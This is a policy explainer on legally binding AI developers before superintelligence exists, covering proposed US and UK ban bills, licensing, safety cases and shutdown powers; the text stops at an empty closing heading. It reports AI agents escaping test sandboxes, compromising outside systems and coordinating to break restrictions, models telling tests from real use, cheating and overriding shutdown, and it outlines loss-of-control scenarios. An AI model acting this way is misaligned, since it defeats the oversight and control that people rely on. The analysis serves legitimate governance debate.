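# Can governments bind AI developers before superintelligence exists?

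## What a binding rule on an unbuilt AI system would be

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would surpass human ability across most cognitive tasks, including scientific research, programming and persuasion. No such system existed in December 2026, though many leading AI companies had made building one their stated goal. Definitions differ on how broadly it would have to outperform people. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, a press release from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* sets the bar at "essentially all" of them. In American government documents, the term now also covers existing AI such as spam filters. According to IBTimes UK's *Bill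 O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits.

A binding duty is a legal obligation that a court or agency can penalize someone for breaching. Nobody can place one on a system that does not exist, so the duty has to fall on the companies trying to build it and govern the steps they take. Those steps are much the same for every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time).

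### How developers make a frontier model

Development begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network predicts the data well. This takes months on a very large number of specialised chips. Lawmakers usually measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) gives the same threshold, 10^26 operations, for a Utah bill and for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives. A law could require the developer to notify an authority, assess the risks or obtain permission before pretraining. This is the earliest point at which a duty could apply, but danger is hardest to judge at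 this stage because there is no model to examine yet.

After pretraining, developers train the model further by giving it practice tasks, rewarding good results and refining it for particular uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied at this stage, or from letting the finished model use more computing power when it answers. A rule based only on the size of the pretraining run would therefore miss a growing share of progress. Lawmakers could partly close that gap by requiring a reassessment whenever further training makes the model markedly more capable.

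The company's own staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test the model. A statute could prescribe the tests or who performs them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Testing can also do damage. According to Mondaq (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a controlled test of their hacking abilities and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

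A company can use a model in-house before releasing it, or instead of releasing it. Lawyers and researchers call this internal deployment, and it may matter more for superintelligence than any other stage, because a company can use its newest model to write code and run experiments for the next one. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. All of this could happen without any customer seeing the model, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not cover it.

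Release comes last, either as a paid service or as a file of weights that anyone can download. Duties at release are the most familiar kind because they resemble ordinary product rules. They also take effect the latest, and if the developer has published the weights, no later order can recall the copies.

In practice the stages overlap. Engineers test a model partway through training, and colleagues may already be using an early version. A statute would have to name events that an inspector could date, such as the start of a training run or the first internal use.

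### From warning to prohibition

Suppose a company trained its last model with 5 × 10^25 operations and now plans a run ten times larger, of 5 × 10^26. In a similar real case, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, revealed on 30 November 2026 that his company had postponed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January 2027 to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows its developers' intentions. The delay was voluntary, and Anthropic could reverse it at will. What the law might demand of the imaginary company depends on how strong the duty is.

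Official guidance is the weakest form of caution because it creates no legal obligation. An agency might warn that runs above 10^26 operations deserve outside review, but a company could start one without review and face no penalty. The renaming order shows the same limit on a small scale, since it binds federal agencies, which answer to the president, but not broadcasters. Shamik reports in *‘Accuracy in language’* that when a Fox News host kept saying "artificial" in late November, Trump could only complain online and predict that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his term mandatory.

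Voluntary promises are no stronger. In September, Trump and the heads of several large technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that tried and failed to do this would not violate any statute.

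A warning becomes a duty only when ignoring it has a consequence, which a legislature normally has to create. It could require any developer that receives a warning to answer it in writing before training starts, and fine those that do not. Requests from Congress differ from subpoenas in the same way. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* The companies may decline, but from January the same Democrats will hold subpoena power, and a company that defies a subpoena for its records risks prosecution or a court order.

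A duty of care is the lightest enforceable obligation. The company must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and if it fails, the people it injures can sue for damages. Nobody has to approve the larger run. If the resulting model later wrecked a hospital's computer network, a court would ask whether a careful developer would have trained and handled it that way, and an official warning that the company had ignored would count against the company. But damages come only after the harm, victims must prove fault and causation, and a company can pay no more than it owns, so liability is little help against a catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside regulation, so that complying with an AI statute would not shield a careless company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough alone, because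 the incentives do not align.

A disclosure duty requires the company to say what it is doing. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, is a typical example. It would have covered any developer whose training runs exceeded 10^26 operations, with the strictest requirements for companies with yearly revenue of $500 million or more. According to Broadband Breakfast, those large developers would have had to publish a public safety plan and report any safety incident to a state office within 15 days. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. The tenfold increase would bring the imaginary company under the law, because its last model fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations and its next would exceed it. The company would then publish its plan and begin the run. A pure disclosure rule allows the run even if the plan is alarming. It penalizes the company, usually with a fine,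 only for disclosing late, falsely or not at all.

A duty to assess and mitigate governs what the company does as well as what it discloses. Before training, the company would have to work out what the larger model might be able to do, who might steal it and how staff would contain it, and then take measures in proportion to the risks. A regulator could fine the company for a careless assessment or order it to fix a weak safeguard, even if nothing had gone wrong, but the company would still decide whether to proceed. Amodei's proposals for federal legislation include this duty at the start of training, the start of internal use, and release.

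Under a prior-approval rule, an authority makes that decision. The company submits a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and can't start the training run until the authority approves. Starting without approval is an offence even if the model turns out to be harmless, and a statute could punish it with fines, an order to halt the run or, for executives, criminal charges.

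Several current proposals stop just short of this. According to Mynavi News's summary, Amodei would let the authorities block training, internal use or release when a model poses unacceptable risks or when its safeguards fall below the standard for its level of capability. Under this blocking power, the larger run would go ahead if an understaffed regulator never reviewed it, whereas under prior approval it would stay on hold. Amodei also proposes a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The imaginary company could not use its newest model on the larger run until that period ended. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself.

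Prohibition is the strongest duty, under which a company could not get permission for a banned project however good its safety case. The statute could back the ban with prison terms or the seizure of equipment. It is harder to say whether the ban would cover the larger run, because ten times the computation does not amount to superintelligence and nobody can tell a model's abilities from the size of its training run. If the ban covered only finished systems, the run would be lawful until a superintelligence existed. For that reason, a bill before the UK Parliament would also restrict precursors, the inputs that could contribute materially to building a superintelligence.

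### The precautionary principle

All the stronger duties would constrain a company before anyone has shown that its model is dangerous. The usual justification comes from environmental policy. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The declaration is not a treaty and concerns the environment, so it places no duty on any AI developer, but its reasoning is easy to apply to AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. That figure is a personal judgement, not a measured frequency, but it describes the kind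 of threat the principle addresses, one that is very grave and impossible to confirm in advance.

On a weak reading, the principle only bars regulators from citing a lack of proof of danger as a reason to wait. A regulator facing the larger run could still choose any measure that seemed worthwhile, from a reporting rule to a ban. The wording of Principle 15 supports this reading, especially its requirement that measures be cost-effective.

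The strong reading puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the activity is safe before it begins. The Future of Life Institute takes this position in calling for a prohibition that would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably. The two readings differ when the evidence is inconclusive. If the regulator cannot show that the larger run will produce something dangerous and the company cannot show that it will not, the weak reading lets the regulator act on its own judgement, while the strong reading keeps the run on hold.

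Taken literally, the strong reading comes close to a ban. The company cannot test a model it has not trained, and tests on the trained model may mislead. To approve anything, an authority would have to accept less than proof, and would then have to judge again how much risk is acceptable. Delay also has risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because people would forgo its benefits. If either consequence is serious, precaution alone cannot settle whether to err toward delay or development.

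### Four positions, and the politics of December 2026

The debate has four positions. Some would prohibit superintelligence, as US Senator Bernie Sanders and British MP Alex Sobel propose. Others would allow development to continue only after an authority has accepted evidence of safety. A third group would leave that decision to developers but require them to disclose their plans, submit to audits and report incidents. A fourth group opposes mandatory approval and would rely on voluntary commitments and existing law. Actual proposals combine these positions, and Amodei's has elements of at least two.

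In the United States the balance between them is about to change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027. According to AP, its leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting, though lawmakers have not agreed on which should go into a final bill.

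Trump remains president until January 2029 and prefers what he calls "self-policing". In September he answered calls for guardrails by saying that the country needs only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). His administration has opposed even disclosure rules. In February the White House wrote to the Utah senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. Before the midterms Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026), and he repeated the threat after it did.

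The vote counts in Congress favour Trump. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over four Republicans even to send him one. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which with every member voting means eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives. Some Republicans may be willing to join them. A Democrat and a Republican worked together on the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain a way to shut them down. But the Senate blocked a similar Republican bill in September. The television commentator Bill O'Reilly has said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a law regulating AI, but Trump has promised to do so.

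Democrats may also lose Republican support by asking for stricter rules. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and to let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him.

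## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

When a drug or an aircraft proves dangerous, regulators can usually take it out of use, courts can punish the manufacturer, and engineers can fix the fault. People who want to prohibit superintelligence argue that a system more capable than its makers could make all of these remedies impossible, so governments have to act before the system exists.

### The argument from irreversibility

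Supporters of a prohibition argue that losing control of a superintelligence would be permanent, and that nobody can yet show that people could keep control of one. They add that the threat of punishment would not deter anyone if losing control also destroyed the courts. They conclude that the law must stop companies from developing such a system, because intervening at any later stage would be too late.

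Supporters of a ban believe that losing control of a superintelligence would be permanent because it would, by definition, be better than people at everything they would need to do to regain control. People would have to find the system in the world's computer networks, out-plan it and persuade one another to shut it down. Cutting the power to one data centre would achieve little if the system had copied itself to other machines. Supporters therefore object even to limited experiments, according to *Superintelligence ban* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

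The evidence so far comes from systems much weaker than superintelligence. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, reports that OpenAI lost control of more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) in July. It says the agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations during tests. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the models connected to the internet. Developers can evidently lose control of a model without noticing. But they regained control in both cases, so permanent loss remains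 a prediction about systems that people could no longer outwit.

A critic could deny that prediction on the grounds that the first systems to surpass people might do so only narrowly and would still depend on chips, electricity and repairs that people supply. Supporters reply that the prediction only has to be plausible, since no later success would make up for a permanent loss. Some people building the technology think it is more than plausible. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Like Amodei's one in four, this is a personal estimate.

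The claim that nobody can yet demonstrate control has the most support, including from developers. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), an article by a Labour supporter of a ban, quotes OpenAI's view that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them", and that this needs more technical work. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, has found that cheating may become harder to detect as models become more capable. It defines cheating as pursuing a task in ways that go beyond the instructions or break the stated rules. This evidence describes the present, so it supports a ban that lasts until someone can demonstrate control. A permanent ban requires the further claim that nobody ever will, or that no demonstration could be trusted.

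Suppose a company believes that a project has a 90% chance of earning it £100 billion and a 10% chance of producing a system that disables the state. Under a law that fined it only for causing harm, the company would pay no fine if the project succeeded, because there would be no harm, and none if the system disabled the state, because nobody would be left to collect. Raising the fine would therefore not deter it. The company's executives would suffer in the catastrophe too, which ought to worry them more than a fine. But they might consider only their own losses, and they might expect a rival to take the same gamble anyway.

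A penalty for starting a forbidden project avoids this problem, because the courts are still working when the project starts. That is the reason for regulating development, but it doesn't by itself favour a ban, since a licensing law would also punish a company for starting without permission. Supporters of a ban must also argue that no regulator can currently tell a safe project from a disastrous one, so no application should be approved. Someone who thinks that tests on today's models reveal enough to judge the next ones can accept the rest of the argument and still choose licensing. A critic who opposes both has to deny either that permanent loss of control is likely enough to legislate against or that a national ban would prevent it.

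### The October 2025 statement

The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. The statement calls for the prohibition to last until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and control and strong public support.

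Of the two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus would address the worry about control, and public support would address consent. Without public support, the ban would continue even if every scientist agreed that the system was safe. The signatories had reasons to want both conditions, because they also feared harms that a perfectly controllable system could cause, such as making human workers obsolete. Neither condition comes with a test, so a statute that adopted them would have to specify which body decides when scientists agree and whether public support is measured by a poll, a referendum or a vote in the legislature.

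The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured developing it quickly. The 64% includes people who want proof of safety first and might be content with a licensing system, so the poll shows broad support for restraint but is much weaker evidence of support for a permanent ban. The poll also came from an organisation that campaigns for prohibition.

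The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Sanders introduced in March, cites the statement, among other warnings, to justify a halt to building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. By September, Sanders wanted to outlaw the technology itself.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced this second bill on 3 September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The two sponsors unveiled the legislation on 23 September.

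The bill would permanently ban any person or company from developing or deploying a superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals. Developers of other advanced AI would have to pause until a new federal regulator had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. They could then resume under a licensing system, which would require them to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

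The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of scientists. It would monitor frontier models throughout their lifecycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Casar told reporters that the bill also bans less capable AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. He also said that it targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. These bans matter because a company would need the final approval only to release a model publicly. If it kept the model for its own researchers, the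 department would have to rely on monitoring and the bans to stop it from using the model to build a successor.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their description of the ban before they introduced the bill. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system that could destroy or disempower humanity. The change could matter in practice. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term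 that usually means AI equal to people. With the word "match" in the ban, a prosecutor could have argued that Astra was already illegal.

The sponsors also changed how they described models that can override a shutdown command. On 3 September they said the ban would cover these models. The later release lists overriding a shutdown among the dangerous capabilities whose removal the department would supervise, which suggests that a developer could repair the model instead of destroying it.

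The pause has no fixed end date. It would last until the department, which doesn't exist yet, was running and had written its rules. The president nominates cabinet secretaries, so a president who disliked the law could leave the post empty and prolong the pause, or pick someone who would end it with weak rules. The sponsors still want a pause because they say companies have not kept their own promises. Sanders's office notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each pledged to pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and said in September that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next training run after that statement. In the release that Orlando Advocate reprints, Sanders argued that slowing down is not enough, because a driver heading for a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator.

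Some employees of AI companies support a ban on superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Both statements come from the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But even some AI safety campaigners have been more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the bill's sponsors with taking the subject seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

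The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders and Casar would then have to introduce it again. In September they said it should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won both houses. Democrats have since won both, but the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and face Trump's veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He was using the word for AI in general, but he plainly opposed a pause.

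### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The British bill began with ControlAI, a campaign group whose backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. ControlAI wants countries to ban superintelligence at home as a first step toward an international agreement, but it first called for tighter AI regulation more broadly. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that more than 100 parliamentarians backed that call while Keir Starmer was prime minister. In 2026, with ControlAI's backing, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cyber security bill to let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the government did not.

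ControlAI wrote the bill for a full ban with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as the group explains in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced the bill in September. By October, more than 70 MPs and peers had urged the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a legal prohibition, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026).

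ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. These bodies would have to enforce any law against it, so the definition incorporates the argument about deterrence. The Home Secretary, who oversees policing and domestic security, would be responsible for the law.

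The draft makes it a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one, with sentences of up to life in prison. A company that intentionally tried to develop one could not defend itself by showing that it meant to benefit people, that it followed a voluntary safety code or that the work was part of other research. The ban also binds the Crown, so the government could not build a superintelligence either.

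Much of the draft deals with precursors. It would regulate computing power through monitoring. The Home Secretary would designate major suppliers, which would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each one receives and, as far as they know, what it is for. All suppliers, designated or not, would have to report any customer they suspected of breaking the law.

Developers would face direct restrictions on four skills: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The restrictions would apply when a model can do these things without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to screen training data and avoid rewarding behaviour that improves these skills. Before imposing such precautions, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each one reduces the risk and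 why the rules are no stricter than necessary. That assessment would then need the Home Secretary's review at least every six months.

The draft bans automated AI research outright. It defines this as research in which an AI system helps determine the aims or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. An engineer could still ask a model to write the code for an experiment she had designed, but a company could not leave its models to choose experiments, run them and train a successor overnight.

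These rules would affect ordinary frontier models long before anyone came close to building a superintelligence. Deliberately making a model materially better at hacking would count as facilitating the development of a superintelligence. If the improvement was a side effect, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk, and the verdict would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have taken more care or stopped. General-purpose models tend to improve at hacking as they improve at programming, so a company training them in Britain could face that question with each new generation.

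The draft also requires the government to seek a worldwide ban. Ministers would have to convene or co-convene at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament on the negotiations. Because the duty is only to seek a ban, the government would break the law if it never opened talks, but not if other countries turned it down.

The bill's prospects are poor. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, one from an MP who is not acting for the government, and such bills rarely become law. It was due for its second reading, the first debate on its general principles, on 13 November 2026, but it had no government support. Burnham has since proposed a different plan. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that he wants countries to agree on human control of AI systems, transparency and incident reporting,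 independent assessment of companies, and benefits for the public. He hopes to secure the agreement at a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. None of his four safeguards is a ban, although he gave MPs a warning similar to ControlAI's, that AI might come to develop itself with little or no human involvement.

### What a ban would give up

A permanent ban would also mean losing whatever good a superintelligence might do. If such a system could cure diseases that human researchers haven't been able to cure, people would die of those diseases because of the ban. Amodei cites the loss of benefits as one of his reasons for opposing even a pause.

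Supporters of a ban reply that narrower AI would remain legal and could deliver most of what people want. Casar has said that the American bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. A LabourList article argues that growth, better public services and medical advances can come from AI that people use as a tool, and that a ban would push companies toward building such tools.

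The reply works well for specialised systems. A program that only reads X-rays or predicts the shape of proteins does not learn to hack as it improves. The reply works less well for widely used general-purpose models, because their skills improve together. ControlAI accepts this connection in its draft, which would make developers manage harmless abilities, such as programming, that are likely to carry over into the dangerous ones. The draft requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk, but keeping a model from getting better at hacking could still mean limiting its programming ability. In the United States, the pause would hold up useful advanced models along with dangerous ones.

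The benefits lost to a ban also depend on whether it can end. Under the October 2025 statement, the benefits would be delayed until the two conditions were met. The American bill has no such conditions, so Congress would have to repeal the ban, and it might be slow to do so even after the science had changed. Supporters can answer that people could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. But delay also does irreversible harm, because patients would die waiting for cures. A ban is therefore easier to defend the more likely the catastrophe is, and the more of those patients narrower AI could save in the meantime.

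## The case for allowing development only after safety checks

Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models. He rejects the assumption, made when weighing a catastrophe against lost cures, that the chance of catastrophe is fixed. If he is right, a law can lower the risk and keep the technology by letting a project go ahead only once its developer has met certain conditions.

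The usual comparison is with aircraft. A badly designed airliner can kill hundreds of people, but regulators make the manufacturer prove its design is safe instead of banning flight. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aeroplanes. People would keep the benefits of every model that passed the safety checks. The strictest version of this approach would also put the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong reading of the precautionary principle requires.

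Safety conditions can change as people learn more. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, wrote that nobody understood the main risks well enough for lawmakers to write good detailed rules, yet the research could take decades to mature. He recommended that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought that anything beyond disclosure laws would probably miss the real dangers, because their form was still unclear. He called for binding tests after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how well AI could find weaknesses in software. He expects to want stricter measures if AI comes to look less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material.

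The developer would usually present its evidence as a safety case, which aviation and nuclear power already use (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories, of which the simplest is that the system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe. A developer can support that claim for a weak model by trying hard to make it do damage and failing, but nobody could make the same claim for a superintelligence. Its developer would have to show something harder, such as that the controls on it are strong enough, and supporters of a ban say nobody can show that. A strict authority would therefore refuse permission until someone could, which in practice would be the same as a ban. The two camps disagree mainly over whether to trust an authority to refuse.

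### What triggers the check

Several proposals place the check at release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The imaginary company whose last model took 5 × 10^25 operations would already be covered if it met either financial threshold. Independent testers would examine each model for the four dangers that Quartz (2026) lists: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

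U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system unless its developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so using a model in-house would not break that rule. But the duty to join the programme applies before deployment, because the bill counts companies taking steps to start a training run as developers.

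The incidents of summer 2026 weakened the case for waiting until release to check a model's safety. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in development and testing, and no customer had access to them. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) concludes that the law has to make the development process itself safe. Amodei also came to support earlier checks. In June he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. By November he also wanted assessments at the start of training and at the start of internal use, which would cover alignment, monitoring and security, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

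A check made before training has no model to examine, so it has to rely on the company's security, its staffing and the behaviour of its previous models. OpenAI has set out how a developer might make a safety case for a training run and is trying to follow that plan. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the plan would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but does not know whether it would be enough.

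### Who decides

Under Hawley's bill, the Department of Energy would do the testing. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street under government oversight. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first, and review would be required to enter the market once the process was shown to work, according to Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026).

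An episode in June persuaded Hassabis that Washington needed such a body. Days after Anthropic gave a small group of organisations its most capable models, the Commerce Department suspended access to them under export controls. It restored access three weeks later. American officials can therefore already stop a model in some circumstances, but in this case they relied on their own judgement, with no standing process that a company could plan around.

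OpenAI would leave more to the industry. Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, the company published a plan for limiting superintelligence that relies on standards agreed among companies and gives the government no specific role, Diario TI reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

Companies know their own models best, so any tester will need their help. But an auditor whom a developer hires and pays has a reason to please it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers. She argues that with so few, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps sooner and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Amodei would also place embedded evaluators inside every frontier company, much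 as bank supervisors work inside banks, to check whether staff follow the company's stated safety practices. Companies have so far given such evaluators less access than promised.

### Whether the decider can refuse

In June 2026, OpenAI published the framework that Khan reviewed. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would make the final decision, then publish the findings and its response to them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

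Khan concludes that this "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory. She also objects that the rule would be weakest when the centre was busiest, because models would go through automatically if it missed its deadline. The rule could instead give it a short extension. OpenAI's framework would keep developers liable for severe harm, but liability would not undo a catastrophe.

Hawley's bill would require developers to take part in its programme before releasing a model, but not to pass its safety checks. A developer that stayed out of the programme, or deployed a model without joining it, would be fined at least $1 million a day. Developers would also have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. The department would give the company a formal report on the risks it found, but the company could lawfully release the model the next day, even if the report was terrible.

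The programme's main purpose is to gather evidence for a later law. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The minimum fine is small for the largest companies. Kahn reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day. Anthropic's framework would tie fines to a company's global revenue and raise them for repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

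Of the three plans, Amodei's November plan gives the most power to whoever decides, since regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Some of these blocks would depend on capability thresholds, which he prefers to a cap on computing power. But he proposes no thresholds himself and would leave a qualified agency to set them, so the plan could lead to a strict law or a lenient one.

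Mowshowitz supports the plan's risk assessments and tests but doubts they would have much effect, because a company that wanted to game a risk report probably could. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps a separate one for its own decisions. Even a regulator with the power to refuse permission needs evidence good enough to justify a refusal.

### Shutdown powers

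Some bills, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, allow development without a prior check and provide for an emergency shutdown instead. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, also contains an emergency shutdown authority. It makes a Commerce Department official responsible for enforcement, and Mowshowitz warns in *AI #179 Part 2* that if this official chose not to act, nobody else could, including the states.

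Sobel's amendment on shutting down British data centres was meant as a last resort for both operational and security emergencies, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The government has shown little interest in legislating. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*).

Emergency shutdown powers attract wide support because they would rarely interrupt anyone's work. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that a kill switch might win a veto-proof majority in Congress. But officials can only use a shutdown power if they learn of the emergency in time, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its July incident. A British order also could not reach copies of a model running abroad. Shutdown powers are more useful as a backup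 to earlier checks than as a substitute for them.

### Limiting the pace of development

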